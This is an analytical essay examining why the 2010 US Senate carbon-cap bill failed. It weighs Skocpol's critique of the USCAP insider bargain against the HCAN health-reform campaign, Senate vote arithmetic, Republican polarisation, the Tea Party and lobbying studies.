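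Nobody could do the same for the carbon cap. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion disrupted the Senate bargaining in April, environmental groups to the left of USCAP became more opposed to the draft bills, but they had no network across the states that could push for a different bill.

### Why the climate campaign lost, in Skocpol's account

According to Skocpol, the trouble began with unequal bargaining inside USCAP. Its member companies could sign the blueprint and still oppose the bill through their trade associations, and they stood to lose little if the talks collapsed.

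The environmental groups had relied entirely on the talks, and they wanted a law more than the companies did. Fred Krupp, who led the Environmental Defense Fund, had built his career on the idea that bargains with business would protect the environment. The side that needs a deal more and has fewer alternatives will usually concede more. There was no such imbalance among HCAN's members, because none had a reason to hope that health reform would fail.

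This explains the bill's weak terms better than it explains its defeat. A bill with more free allowances should have been easier to pass, because more industries could accept it. But the concessions also drove away supporters. By the spring of 2010, the Sierra Club, Greenpeace and others were angry that Senate negotiators were willing to take away the Environmental Protection Agency's power to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act. An observer in one important state told Skocpol that many environmentalists there, if they knew of the legislation at all, thought it fell too far short to be worth rallying for. The observer admitted this was anecdotal, and Skocpol offers no survey of activists to support it.

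Skocpol is scathing about the division of work between the insiders who wrote the bill and the advertisers who sought public goodwill for it. The advertisers hoped this goodwill would make senators feel safe voting for a cap, but most people had no way to tell what the bill would do for them.

Opponents then claimed that the bill would cost each family up to $3,100 a year, many times the government's estimate. Supporters' advertisements offered families no benefit as specific as the cost opponents claimed. Health reformers could show viewers a patient whose insurer had refused to pay for treatment. Skocpol concedes that climate advertisers had a harder job but doubts they made much effort.

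Skocpol thinks the approach misjudged legislators, who know that support in a poll can be broad but shallow and pay more attention to organised groups in their own states and districts. A few hundred local union members who keep ringing their senator's office will do more for a bill than ten thousand people who mildly approve of it.

Only 24% of respondents in the Rasmussen poll said they understood cap-and-trade, but Skocpol gives no matching figure for health reform, so the poll doesn't show that voters understood cap-and-trade less well. Plenty of voters would have struggled to explain an insurance exchange. She also reports that the public became warier of both bills during 2009 and 2010, though only cap-and-trade failed.

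Skocpol's doubts about advertising have stronger support. Interest groups spent record sums on television advertisements about health reform. In *Issue Advertising and Legislative Voting on the Affordable Care Act*, Reynolds and Hall matched the advertising on each station to congressional districts and found negligible evidence that it changed how House members voted in committee or on the floor. Advertisements for a carbon cap probably did no better. But HCAN bought advertisements too, and Philanthropy Roundtable reports that it announced a first purchase of $1.5 million at its launch in July 2008. Skocpol replies, in effect, that HCAN's advertising reinforced an existing grassroots organisation, whereas the climate advertisements mostly ran without one.

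Her remaining objection concerns the US constitutional system. In many parliamentary systems, leaders of business, labour and advocacy groups can agree on a bargain and hand it to the government, whose party then votes it through. Members of Congress answer to the voters of their own state or district, and the president cannot order them how to vote. Congressional committees also insist on writing their own versions of important bills. Groups that disliked the bargain, or took part in it and wanted more, can therefore fight it again in every committee and every district.

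Skocpol had written a book about her main example, Clinton's health plan. By her account, 500 representatives of organised interests worked on it in private for months, and many of the same interests then lobbied against the resulting bill, which failed.

Waxman-Markey is an awkward case for this argument because the House passed the bill, which owed a great deal to USCAP's bargain. Skocpol attributes its passage to a large Democratic majority and to Speaker Nancy Pelosi, whom she ranks among the strongest leaders in the House's history. On that reading, the House, unlike the Senate, behaved rather like a parliament for a few months.

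Health reform also counts against the general claim about parliaments. Supporters of the health bill bargained with industry too, offering insurers, hospitals and manufacturers new revenue in return for their cooperation, so a bargain with business was not enough to defeat a bill in that Congress. But the health campaign also had an organised constituency, while the climate campaign had little besides its bargains. This narrower contrast holds up better than the general claim.

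### What Skocpol does not claim

Skocpol sees nothing inherently wrong with bargains that involve business, and she expects any future carbon law to need some. Her position is more moderate than a call for protest instead of lobbying, though readers could easily take the report that way. Nonprofit Quarterly (2013) thought its conclusion sounded like "a broad social movement, not an insider strategy".

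Skocpol is just as critical of environmentalists who gave up on Congress after the defeat and turned to towns, states and universities. She welcomes local work, but it cannot put a price on carbon across the whole economy, and she does not think regulators could do the job alone with Congress against them. She wants an inside-outside strategy like HCAN's, with national organisations linked to local ones. She also thinks funders should support several coalitions that push in roughly the same direction by different methods, whereas climate foundations had adopted a single ranked plan in 2007.

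Skocpol also does not say that climate reformers would have won in 2010 if they had copied HCAN. She argues that by 2009 changes in the Republican Party had made the insider bargain "virtually impossible to pull off". In a later lecture, *Making sense of the past and future politics of global warming*, Skocpol (2014) said Republicans could no longer compromise from 2007. If she is right, a climate version of HCAN would probably have lost too, because the bill needed Republican votes.

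Her advice is therefore mostly about the next attempt, which she did not expect before about 2017. She suggested building a coalition around cap-and-dividend, though she did not endorse a particular bill and granted that the 2009 version had never been a realistic alternative. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which commissioned her report, had an interest in this recommendation because it had spent about $1 million encouraging around a dozen state groups to work on cap-and-dividend. She discloses this, dismisses the effort as a modest start, and says the fund left the report's contents entirely to her.

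### Where the two cases differ

Comparing two campaigns cannot show which of their many differences decided the results. Skocpol admits that health and climate differ in important ways, but some of those differences weaken her argument more than she acknowledges.

Democrats had wanted comprehensive health reform for decades. In the 2008 primaries, John Edwards, Hillary Clinton and Obama all consulted the same experts and offered variants of the same plan. Soskis writes that a consensus was already forming before HCAN existed, for several reasons, including the failure of reform in 1994, the example of Massachusetts and a growing sense that the health system was in crisis. According to many of the analysts he consulted, HCAN helped to maintain that consensus.

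Skocpol calls the new spending on organisation in the health campaign "fairly minimal", and explains that the candidates' campaigns had brought together everyone who wanted reform. If so, the Democratic Party did much of what she credits to HCAN. Climate reformers could not have bought the equivalent with a $27 million grant.

Regional divisions were also worse for the carbon cap, though less so in the House than one might expect. In the House, 44 Democrats had voted against Waxman-Markey, and *Explaining the Democratic "No" Votes* (Kilgore, 2010) counts 34 against the final health bill. The gap was much wider in the Senate, where every Democrat voted for health reform, while those from coal and oil states were always likely to oppose a cap.

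HCAN's model might have worked poorly in those states. Unions were central to HCAN, and Skocpol acknowledges that unions with members in the carbon industries may well side with employers. An organiser in West Virginia looking for a large, disciplined local membership to press for a carbon cap might have found that the unions, the obvious candidates, opposed it.

The reforms also offered voters different things. Health reform promised subsidised insurance to more than 30 million people who had none. A carbon cap would raise energy prices within a few years to prevent damage that would mostly come later and affect the whole world. Better organisers could have explained this more clearly, but they would still have been asking for a sacrifice. Skocpol reasonably answers that reformers chose a design with no visible payment to households and could choose a different one.

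The Senate's rules made an even larger difference. Budget reconciliation lets certain tax and spending bills pass the Senate by simple majority, avoiding a filibuster. After Brown's election, the Democrats could no longer pass a revised health bill in the ordinary way. Instead, without needing any Republican votes, the House passed the Senate's bill unchanged, and both chambers used reconciliation to pass a second bill with the changes House members wanted.

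The carbon cap could not pass the same way, because the Senate had voted in 2009 to rule out reconciliation for cap-and-trade legislation and had passed no climate bill of its own that the House could accept. Skocpol credits HCAN's affiliates with helping to persuade Democratic senators to use reconciliation for health reform, but she does not mention that the Senate had ruled it out for the carbon cap.

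This difference alone might account for the opposite results. By the summer of 2010 the climate bill had at most 54 possible votes in the Democratic bloc, too few to overcome a filibuster but enough to pass under reconciliation. That count is generous, since other Democrats were wavering, and some parts of a cap might not have qualified as budget measures. Still, a bill with majority support would have had a real chance under the rules that saved health reform.

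A defender of Skocpol could reasonably reply that Democrats controlled the Senate in 2009, so the vote to rule out reconciliation could succeed only with Democratic help. Pressure from their home states might have changed some of those Democrats' votes, but in early 2009 the climate campaign had no state network to apply it. Clean Energy Works was brand new or did not yet exist (sources disagree on the date), while HCAN had been at work since the previous summer. This argument is speculative, though, because nobody tried to win those votes that way.

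### Did HCAN change any votes?

Skocpol's argument depends on HCAN having made a difference, and the evidence for that is thin. She and the political scientist Lawrence Jacobs interviewed people who had worked on health legislation, especially in the Senate. "They all pooh-poohed HCAN's efforts," she reports. She still thinks they probably owed their success partly to HCAN.

Skocpol overrules her own interviewees, which is a little convenient for her argument, but she has some grounds for it. She and Jacobs talked to the important Senate players in January 2010, before HCAN did most of the work she credits it for. That work was also aimed largely at the House. She supposes that House members and their staff knew more about HCAN, but she does not cite any members who said it had changed their minds.

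Most of Skocpol's account of HCAN comes from a book by Richard Kirsch, who directed the campaign, and from the evaluation that Atlantic commissioned from Cramer and Novick. The evaluators wanted to inform future grants and start a conversation among campaigners. They read campaign documents and interviewed nearly 70 people, a method that could not have isolated HCAN's effect on votes.

Pooley's book on the climate campaign came out before the result, but Kirsch's book on the health-reform campaign came out in 2011, when he knew his side had won. Skocpol therefore lacked the safeguard against hindsight for health reform that she had for the climate campaign.

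Soskis made the most serious independent attempt to settle the matter. He set out to study Atlantic's grant to HCAN, but found that so many other funders were involved that he could not separate out its effect, so he studied them all. He conducted 36 interviews and reached nearly all the important foundations but few congressional staff, so he could not check some of what HCAN and its funders told him about their dealings with legislators. Several major histories of the law give philanthropy little credit for its passage.

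Soskis's interviewees were often sure that outside pressure had mattered but unable to say where. Doneg McDonough, who had worked for HCAN, told him that health reform could not have passed without the outside campaigns that philanthropy had funded. "Beyond that, it gets a little fuzzy," he added. John McDonough, formerly a senior Senate adviser, thought HCAN's main contribution was its sustained involvement, and that looking for a single decisive moment missed the point. Soskis concludes that the larger a legislative victory is, the more groups claim it and the harder it is to say who caused it.

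Obama's campaign organisation had become Organizing for America, a part of the Democratic National Committee. It had a list of 13 million supporters whom the president could write to, and The Nation's *For Obama, Health Care Victory Has 13 Million Fathers* reports that it too believed it had swung votes in the House. An article on the House vote that The Atlantic Philanthropies posted credits Obama's organisation, MoveOn, several unions and HCAN together. Some of these groups were HCAN members acting under their own names, which makes it even harder to separate HCAN's contribution from theirs.

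HCAN was not entirely independent of the White House either. According to The American Prospect, White House strategists were in regular contact with it and at first discouraged activists from organising protests.

Chuck Feeney, the founder of Atlantic Philanthropies, came to share some of these doubts. At a board meeting in July 2010, he questioned the grant and asked whether anyone could tell if it had affected the law at all. The board's chairman answered that the White House had been saying HCAN's work made a huge difference. But the White House had good reason to be polite to the foundation, which had just spent $26.5 million supporting the president's main reform.

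The pattern of votes suggests that organisers could have had only limited influence. Kilgore summarises the statistician Nate Silver's analysis of the House Democrats who voted no in March 2010. A "no" vote was most closely related to Obama's share of the 2008 vote in the member's district and to the member's general ideology and views on abortion. The number of uninsured people in the district and contributions from insurance lobbyists made less difference. A campaign cannot change most of Silver's factors in 18 months. But the final vote was close enough that pressure on even a few wavering members could have decided it, and this kind of analysis would not detect that.

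The fight over the public option comes closest to testing what HCAN could do against resistance. HCAN campaigned for the public option with its full network for well over a year and lost to senators from its own side, including Baucus. It appeared to have more success in March 2010, when it was asking House Democrats to finish a reform that most of them already wanted. A climate network in the summer of 2010 would have faced a fight much more like the one over the public option, because the missing votes belonged to senators who did not want a carbon cap or were afraid to support one.

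## Whether a bargain with business could have won Republican votes

The US Climate Action Partnership needed Republican votes to replace those of Democrats from coal and oil states. It expected its member companies to win those votes, because Republicans had long listened to business. According to Skocpol, reformers "simply assumed" that this would work.

Many people in Washington assumed that a bargain with business could win Republican votes. Dineen reports that Al Gore thought it almost impossible to pass any large reform without permission from the biggest commercial interests it would affect. Kerry, Graham and Lieberman accordingly brought the Chamber of Commerce, the American Petroleum Institute and the electric utilities' trade association into their talks. There was some precedent for this approach, since Skocpol grants that Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund had won Republican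 senators' votes before. But persuading a company to drop its objections to a bill does not secure a senator's vote, and this bill needed quite a few votes.

### Counting to 60

After Scott Brown's election in January 2010, the Democrats and the two independents who caucused with them had 59 Senate votes. Closing debate required 60, so the sponsors would need one Republican, plus another for each Democrat or independent who refused to close debate.

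| Defections from the bloc | Votes left in the bloc | Republicans needed | Share of the 41 Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 54 | 6 | 15% |
| 10 | 49 | 11 | 27% |
| 15 | 44 | 16 | 39% |

Ten Democratic defections in the Senate would have been about normal. Ten Democratic senators opposed the McCain-Lieberman cap in 2003, and 11 opposed it in 2005. The House vote on Waxman-Markey suggests a similar number. Of the 255 House Democrats who voted, 44 opposed the bill, or about 17%, and the same share of the 59-member Democratic caucus in the Senate is ten. Eight of the 176 House Republicans who voted supported the bill, or just under 5%, and the same share of the 41 Senate Republicans is about two.

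If senators had divided as House members did, the bill would have had 49 votes from the Democratic bloc and two from Republicans, nine short of the 60 it needed. This is only a rough guide, but the bill was probably harder to pass in the Senate than in the House, because a thinly populated coal state has as many senators as California.

The sponsors would have needed 11 Republicans to offset ten Democratic defections, but no vote that really tested support for a cap had ever attracted more than seven. Seven would have offset only six defections. By the summer of 2010 the sponsors expected to lose at least five Democrats, so they would have needed at least six Republicans.

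Of the seven Republicans who voted to close debate on the Lieberman-Warner bill in June 2008, only Susan Collins and Olympia Snowe of Maine were still in the Senate in 2010. Democrats had won four of the other five seats in November 2008. In those four states, the election had only replaced a Republican who had voted to advance a cap with a Democrat who might do the same.

### How far apart the parties had moved

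Skocpol measured the parties' positions with the League of Conservation Voters' scorecards. Each year the League picks the environmental votes it considers important and decides which side is pro-environmental. A legislator's score is the percentage of their votes cast on that side. Skocpol averaged the scores for each party across the House and Senate and compared them over 40 years.

| Year | Gap between the parties' average scores, in points | Change over the previous ten years |
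|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 24 | n/a |
| 1980 | 13.5 | 10.5 narrower |
| 1990 | 29 | 15.5 wider |
| 2000 | 63.5 | 34.5 wider |
| 2010 | 73.5 | 10 wider |

In the 1970s and 1980s, Republicans in Congress voted with the League 30% to 40% of the time. Their average last exceeded 30% in 1990, the year of the acid-rain law, and was soon below 20% in most years.

Part of the gap came from Democrats, whose scores rose over the same period. The League also chooses which votes to count, and from the 1990s it counted more votes on climate. Counting more divisive votes widens the gap even if no legislator changes position. That probably explains some of the gap's growth between 1990 and 2000, but probably not most of it.

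A bigger problem with this evidence is that it describes the average Republican, while USCAP needed six or 11 unusual ones. Six Republicans voted for a cap in 2003, even though the gap had already passed 60 points by 2000. Skocpol's figures are good evidence that such Republicans were becoming scarce, but they don't show how many were left.

Her explanation for the gap damages USCAP's plan more than the gap itself does. Republican legislators were not simply following their voters. From the mid-1990s to 2006, Republican and Democratic voters differed by only 10 to 15 points when Gallup asked whether the country spent too little on protecting the environment. Support for such spending grew among voters in both parties between 2002 and 2006.

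Skocpol attributes the shift in Congress to lobbying by carbon-intensive industries and to free-market groups. Some of these groups pressed Republicans never to raise taxes, and legislators who compromised began to worry about primary challengers. Conservative think tanks meanwhile disputed the science. Skocpol cites research by Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman, who found 141 books published between 1972 and 2005 that were sceptical of environmental problems, 130 of them linked to such think tanks. She accepts that this does not prove the books changed any votes. Robert Brulle, the sociologist who disputed Nisbet's figures, thought ideological donors might have done even more than business to promote climate change denial.

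If Brulle is right, chief executives had less influence over Republican votes than USCAP supposed. A Republican senator afraid of a primary challenge would have gained little from Duke Energy's approval. USCAP did not include the people who decide Republican primaries, and none of its members could bargain on their behalf.

### The turn in public opinion after 2007

USCAP launched in January 2007, when the timing must have looked ideal. Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* had reached a large audience, and in February the UN's climate panel reported that the planet was unequivocally warming. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in March 2004 to 41% in March 2007. Republicans were less worried than Democrats, but their concern was growing too.

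Brulle and two other sociologists, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins, combined every question that pollsters had asked repeatedly about climate change into a quarterly index of public concern starting in 2002. Concern peaked in mid-2007 and then fell sharply through 2008. Much of the fall came before the financial crisis of September 2008, so the crisis cannot be the whole explanation.

The three sociologists tested several possible causes and found that politicians' actions had the largest effect. Public concern about climate change fell when Republicans in Congress voted and argued against environmental bills, and rose when Democrats spoke about the danger. The economy and American casualties abroad had modest effects. Extreme weather and news about climate science had no detectable effect.

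Skocpol calls these findings "unusually powerful" because the measurements are quarterly, which makes it easier to see which change came first. That is a little generous, since politicians also read polls, and some may attack a cause because they see support for it weakening.

She also draws on a study of television news by the political scientist Frederick Mayer, who sorted climate stories into six types. One type presented global warming as an approaching tragedy that scientists had discovered. Others presented it as a hoax, regulation as ruinous to the economy, or the science as an open dispute. Fox News ran fewer than a dozen climate stories a year from 2002 to 2004, 39 in 2006, and 190 in 2007.

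Mayer read the transcripts for February 2007 day by day. On the evening of 2 February, Fox first described the UN panel's report straightforwardly, but later featured scientists who said politics had distorted the findings. Over the next few weeks, its programmes mocked Gore and presented climate science as a left-wing campaign. ABC treated the findings as settled. Pew and Gallup polls show that doubts about global warming rose sharply between 2006 and 2007 or 2008, especially among Republicans.

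Skocpol concludes that conservative media deliberately stoked these doubts. The rise in Republican doubt is well documented, but the evidence that Fox caused it is weaker. People who already distrusted Gore may have chosen to watch Fox. Brulle and his colleagues found no independent effect from media coverage, although they believed that politicians' statements reached the public through it. Skocpol also merged five of Mayer's six types of story into one measure of "hoax" and "controversy" stories, so a report that exposed corporate funding of climate denial counts the same as one that called warming a fraud.

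The cause hardly mattered for USCAP, whose companies were trying to reassure Republican senators just as many of those senators' voters were turning against the idea.

Reformers had counted most on John McCain. "We invested a lot in John McCain," one of them told Skocpol. During the 2008 Republican primaries he still supported cap-and-trade in principle, while every other contender attacked him for it. Mitt Romney called it a big tax increase. But McCain had stopped sponsoring climate bills, he missed the June 2008 vote, and he chose as his running mate Sarah Palin, who doubted climate science and wanted more drilling.

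McCain's League scores for 2007, 2008 and 2009 were even lower than those of the Republican leaders in Congress. Skocpol gives the first two scores too much weight, because McCain spent much of 2007 and 2008 campaigning and the League generally counts a missed vote as a vote against its position. The 2009 score is harder to explain this way, because he was back in the Senate by then.

### What USCAP could have known

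Skocpol thinks USCAP's leaders should have seen this coming, because environmentalists themselves compiled the League's scorecards. Yet she says their approach did not look irrational before 2009. It helps to separate what they could have known when they launched the coalition from what they could have known when they published their blueprint two years later.

At the start of 2007, they could have seen the gap between the parties in the League's scores. The League stopped publishing party averages after 2004, without explaining why, but each legislator's score was still public. They also knew that McCain and Lieberman had won only six Republican votes in 2003 and no more than that in 2005. But public concern was high and rising in both parties, and a Republican sponsor of a carbon cap was running for president. Someone weighing this evidence could reasonably have hoped for seven or eight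 Republican votes, though eleven would have been optimistic.

By January 2009 the evidence that a bargain could win Republican votes was much weaker. Public concern about climate change had been falling for about 18 months. McCain's rivals for the Republican nomination had all campaigned against cap-and-trade, and he had lost the election. The 2008 bill had stalled at 48 votes, and most of the Republicans who had supported it were leaving the Senate. That month USCAP's leaders published a plan that still depended on votes from both parties.

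The foundations deserve more criticism for 2009 than for 2007, though it is less clear what else they could have done by then. They had spent two years on the bargain, and nobody can build a network of local supporters in every coal state in a few months. Obama too had wrongly expected some Republican cooperation when he came into office.

### The Tea Party

Republican leaders in Congress decided early in 2009 to oppose nearly everything the new president proposed. According to Skocpol, they reasoned that Obama would get the credit if they helped him and things went well, but that they might win the next election if they blocked him and the economy stayed weak. A company could offer a senator little that would outweigh this, because the calculation had nothing to do with what was in the bill.

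Leaders cannot usually hold every senator to such a line, but in Skocpol's view the Tea Party did. The movement began in February 2009 and grew to about 900 local groups. National organisations with wealthy donors supported its candidates in Republican primaries. When Skocpol and her co-author Vanessa Williamson interviewed members, they found firm opposition to environmental measures of any kind.

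Good estimates of how much protests change politics are rare, because protests tend to be largest in places that already agree with the protesters. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) got round this by using rainfall on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing income taxes, when between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended Tea Party rallies across the country. It compared counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with drier counties that were just as likely to have rain in April and had similar populations and voting records. Since rain on a particular day is a matter of luck, later political differences between the two groups should be due to the rallies.

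Rain cut attendance at the rallies by about half. In the 2010 House elections, the Republican vote share was about 1.5 percentage points higher in counties where it stayed dry. A year and a half after the rallies, people in congressional districts where it stayed dry were also more likely to say they strongly supported the Tea Party.

House members responded as well. The American Conservative Union scores them from 0 to 100 on selected votes. In 2010, members whose districts had dry rallies scored 3 to 4 points higher than members whose districts had rainy ones, or one extra conservative vote out of 24. The study also estimates that a dry rally made a Democratic member 9 percentage points more likely to retire. An effect that large is hard to believe, because fewer than 5% of House Democrats retired.

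To check whether chance could explain their results, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rainfall from 627 past April days when no rallies took place. For Republican votes, about 9% of those days produced an effect at least as large in either direction. The evidence for an effect on elections is therefore decent but not overwhelming. It is stronger for all outcomes combined, where about 3% of past days produced results at least as strong.

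The study supports Skocpol's general view that organised local pressure changes how legislators vote, though in this case the pressure was against her side. It is weaker evidence about the carbon cap, because it covers the House, which passed Waxman-Markey ten weeks after the rallies, and its scores combine votes on many subjects. The effect was also small, a shift of 4 points on a scale where the average Democrat and the average Republican were about 85 points apart. That would sway a member who was already wavering but hardly anyone else. An equally successful movement in favour of a cap would not have produced 11 Republican votes in the Senate.

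Primary defeats may have frightened Republicans more than rallies did. Dineen gives the example of Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman with a lifetime score of 93% from the American Conservative Union. In June 2010 he lost his primary by 42 points to a candidate with Tea Party support. Although Inglis had not voted for Waxman-Markey, he blamed his defeat mostly on his belief that people were changing the climate and that Congress should act. He had also annoyed the Tea Party in other ways.

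One of Skocpol's other examples comes too late to support her argument. Mike Castle of Delaware, one of the eight House Republicans who voted for Waxman-Markey, lost a Senate primary to a Tea Party candidate in September 2010, two months after Reid had given up on the bill. His defeat must have discouraged Republicans from supporting the next climate bill, but it can't explain why they refused to support this one.

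Lindsey Graham's withdrawal is the most important case, because he was the only Republican working on the Senate bill. Like Inglis, he came from South Carolina, and he was worried even though he wasn't due to face voters until 2014. Skocpol thinks his complaint about immigration reform was a pretext. Danielle Rosengarten Vogel, who advised Lieberman on climate policy, told Dineen that the Tea Party "played a major role in derailing our effort".

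Vogel blamed the White House too. By her account, the administration gave away the concessions meant for Republicans, such as more oil drilling, without getting anything in return. That left Graham with nothing to trade and made him look to the left of the president. So at least one insider thought that a bargain with Republicans had been possible and that the president's staff had spoiled it. The staff did handle it badly, but better handling would still have had to win over at least five Republicans besides Graham, and Vogel does not suggest who they might have been.

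Skocpol writes that Republican senators unanimously refused to back any version of a cap. Collins was an exception, since she had sponsored the cap-and-dividend bill with Maria Cantwell. Brown fits Skocpol's claim better. He represented Massachusetts, one of the most environmentally minded states, and the League gave him a score of zero for 2010. If a Republican from Massachusetts would not help, it is hard to see where the sponsors could have found ten Republicans besides Collins.

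### How much lobbying cost the bill

USCAP's companies were supposed to offset the lobbying of companies that opposed the bill. In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, the economists Meng and Rode (2019) tried to measure the outcome of that contest. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), puts firms' total spending on both sides at more than $700 million.

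To work out which side each firm was on, the economists estimated how much the bill would raise or lower the value of every firm listed on the stock market. They did not rely on companies' public statements, because a company may announce its support for a bill for many reasons. DeSmog's *Lobbying Against Key US Climate Regulation 'Cost Society $60 Billion,' Study Finds* (2019) explains that this method let them identify winners and losers without using their own judgement. They then matched the estimates with firms' mandatory lobbying records and found that the more a firm stood to gain or lose, the more it tended to spend on lobbying.

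Meng and Rode found that firms expecting losses from the bill got more for their lobbying money than firms expecting gains. They put this result into a game-theoretic model, in which each firm decides how much to spend based on what it expects the others to do, and calculated that lobbying as a whole reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* puts the chance at 55% without lobbying and 42% with it.

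The much-quoted cost of $60 billion is the harm from having no law multiplied by the 13-point increase in the chance of having no law. Dividing $60 billion by 0.13 shows that the economists must have valued the law at about $460 billion to society.

The study estimates that the bill had a 45% chance of failing without lobbying and a 58% chance with it. Lobbying therefore accounts for 13 of every 58 failures, or a little over a fifth. Given that the bill failed, on these figures it would probably have failed without lobbying too.

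Even the 42% estimate is hard to reconcile with the Senate, where the sponsors were never close to 60 votes. In *Political lobbying and climate policy*, a post for emLab, an environmental research group in Santa Barbara, Meng says the Democrats were "short just a handful of votes", but they were at least six short. The 13-point difference may be more reliable than the two estimates behind it, but it also comes from a model of a single bill, and nobody can check it against a second case.

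The method also leaves out companies without publicly traded shares, such as Koch Industries. If these companies lobbied mostly against the bill, the true effect of lobbying was larger than the study's estimate.

The finding about winners and losers is the most useful one for judging USCAP's strategy. The coalition recruited companies that were willing to negotiate, many of which could expect to gain from the resulting terms. If a dollar of lobbying achieves more for opponents than for supporters, it makes more sense to buy off a company that stands to lose than to sign up another that stands to gain. According to emLab, the economists suggested that Congress could have raised the bill's chances by choosing more carefully which firms got free allowances. This would have cost the Treasury money without adding to emissions.

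The argument for a better bargain with business is reasonable, but such a bargain would have worked only on opponents who wanted something Congress could give them. A power company that burns coal may stop lobbying against a bill if it gets enough free emission allowances, but a Tea Party group in South Carolina would probably have seen those allowances as proof that the bill was corrupt.

Free allowances may have done more to win Democrats than Republicans. Skocpol notes that House Democrats from coal and oil regions bargained hard over Waxman-Markey before voting for it. The bill received 219 votes, 211 of them from Democrats, and could not have passed without some of the members from coal and oil regions. So USCAP's approach helped win votes from politicians who worried about particular industries in their districts, but it failed with those who objected to the bill's sponsors or to regulation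 in general.

### If no Republican would vote yes

The evidence against USCAP's assumption is strong, and it also counts against the view that a grassroots campaign would have won. If no Republican senator would have voted for the bill on any terms, then from January 2010 it would have been one vote short even if the organisers had persuaded every Democrat.

Organisers would have had a better chance of passing a cap in late 2009, when the Democratic bloc still had the 60 votes that passed health reform. They could have tried to win the same 60 votes, but they would have needed every Democrat who represented coal miners, oil workers or people with coal-fired electricity. Ten or 11 Democrats had voted no each time the McCain-Lieberman cap came up. Organisers would have had to win over every senator in a similar position within a few months, during a recession, and in states where the strongest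 unions might have opposed the bill. The Senate was also busy with health reform for most of that time.

If Collins had voted for a cap-and-dividend bill and Snowe had joined her, the sponsors could have lost one Democrat in 2010 and still reached 60 votes. A yearly payment to each resident might have appealed to some coal-state voters more than free allowances for power companies did. But because everyone would have received the same amount, the payments would not have made up for differences in costs, and households that depend on coal-fired electricity would have faced some of the largest increases in their bills.

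So the insiders needed Republicans who had mostly left the Senate or changed their minds, while a grassroots campaign would have needed the kind of Democrats who had never voted for a cap. Those Democrats were perhaps easier to persuade, since they at least belonged to the president's party and some of their House colleagues had come to support one. Neither approach seems likely to have produced 60 votes in 2010.

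The Senate had ruled out using budget reconciliation for a carbon cap. Under reconciliation, the sponsors could have lost nine Democrats and still won with the vice-president's tie-breaking vote. With ten defections, they would have needed only one Republican, and Collins had already backed a cap.

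## The argument among campaigners and funders, 2010 to 2014

After Harry Reid gave up on the climate bill in July 2010, the people who had worked for it spent years arguing about why they had lost. Skocpol read their explanations and noticed that each group blamed the others and thought the best way forward was whatever it had "favored all along." David Roberts, who wrote about climate politics for the online magazine Grist, liked the remark but thought Skocpol was as prone to this as anyone.

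Votes, grant records and witnesses can settle some of these disputes, such as whether anyone seriously tried to organise support outside Washington. Other disputes are about what would have happened if Obama had pushed harder or the bill had been simpler. Evidence can make some answers to those more likely than others, but writers have more room to believe what suits them.

### The first explanations

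The leaders of the biggest environmental groups blamed the president's timetable. The Carbon Tax Center, which campaigns for a tax on carbon emissions, reports that Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund and Dan Lashof of the Natural Resources Defense Council complained that Obama had doomed the carbon cap by putting health reform first. Both men's organisations had worked for years on USCAP's bargain, so they had reason to prefer an explanation that didn't blame the bargain.

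Four months after the defeat, Northrop and Bailey (2010), who ran the Rockefeller Brothers Fund's climate grants, gave a longer list of causes in *Sustainable Development Program Review, 2005–2010*. They blamed extreme partisanship, the recession, and a crowded agenda in which health reform competed for Obama's attention. They also pointed out that emitting carbon dioxide had always been free, which makes any price on it hard to introduce.

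Skocpol's objection that the recession and Obama cannot both explain the defeat works only against someone who thinks each explains it entirely. A recession can make a bill difficult but not impossible to pass, and a difficult bill needs more help from a president than an easy one.

The Rockefeller Family Fund, which is separate from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, commissioned a second report alongside Skocpol's, and the two reports disagree on this point. *The Too Polite Revolution* (Bartosiewicz and Miley, 2013) counts both the recession and Obama's choice of health reform among the significant causes of the defeat. The fund gave the two journalists full editorial freedom, and they interviewed more than 75 people from all sides. Skocpol drew on those interviews, so she and they weighed much of the same evidence differently.

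Groups to the left of USCAP blamed the bill itself. Hansen explains in *Cultivating the Grassroots* that people who lived near power plants disliked the bill because a plant that buys allowances or offsets can go on polluting, and the pollutants emitted with the carbon dioxide make its neighbours ill. The oldest and dirtiest plants may also have the most reason to buy.

Skocpol agreed that the concessions had put off potential supporters, but she did not think removing them would have been enough to pass the bill. A tougher bill would probably have lost some of the coal-state Democrats who had bargained for free allowances, and Waxman-Markey passed the House by only seven votes.

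### The funders examine their own record

The Rockefeller Brothers Fund spent $38.5 million on climate change between 2005 and 2010. By 2005, its staff had concluded that Congress would act only when most of the people demanding a law came from outside the environmental movement. Skocpol told funders something similar in 2013.

The staff found only a few such groups to support. Most were small and short of money, and other climate donors rarely funded them. The staff gave grants to organisations of evangelical Christians, farmers, veterans and young people, among others, and repeatedly brought them together at the fund's conference centre outside New York. One grant launched 1Sky, a campaign to build grassroots support for a federal law. The staff hoped 1Sky would unite all these groups, but it only partly succeeded, because the groups were still building their own organisations while trying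 to work together.

So at least one foundation had tried something like Skocpol's remedy, and the bill still failed. But it was a weak trial, because the $38.5 million also paid for state climate plans, economic arguments and work on an international treaty, while HCAN alone raised $47 million for a single law. Many of the fund's new allies also had impressive spokesmen, such as retired admirals who might persuade a Senate panel about oil imports, but few members who could fill a town-hall meeting in Ohio.

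Northrop and Bailey reviewed their own programme fairly kindly, calling the state and local work "highly successful" and finding most of the causes of the defeat outside it. But they admitted that climate advocates had done almost nothing in late 2009 to answer "Climategate", when stolen emails from a British university appeared to show scientists hiding evidence. Six later inquiries found no malpractice. In their opening list of lessons, they also call for "less groupthink around policy options", but they never explain the phrase and they omit it from the fuller list at the end. It deserved an explanation, because the large climate funders had all backed a single policy.

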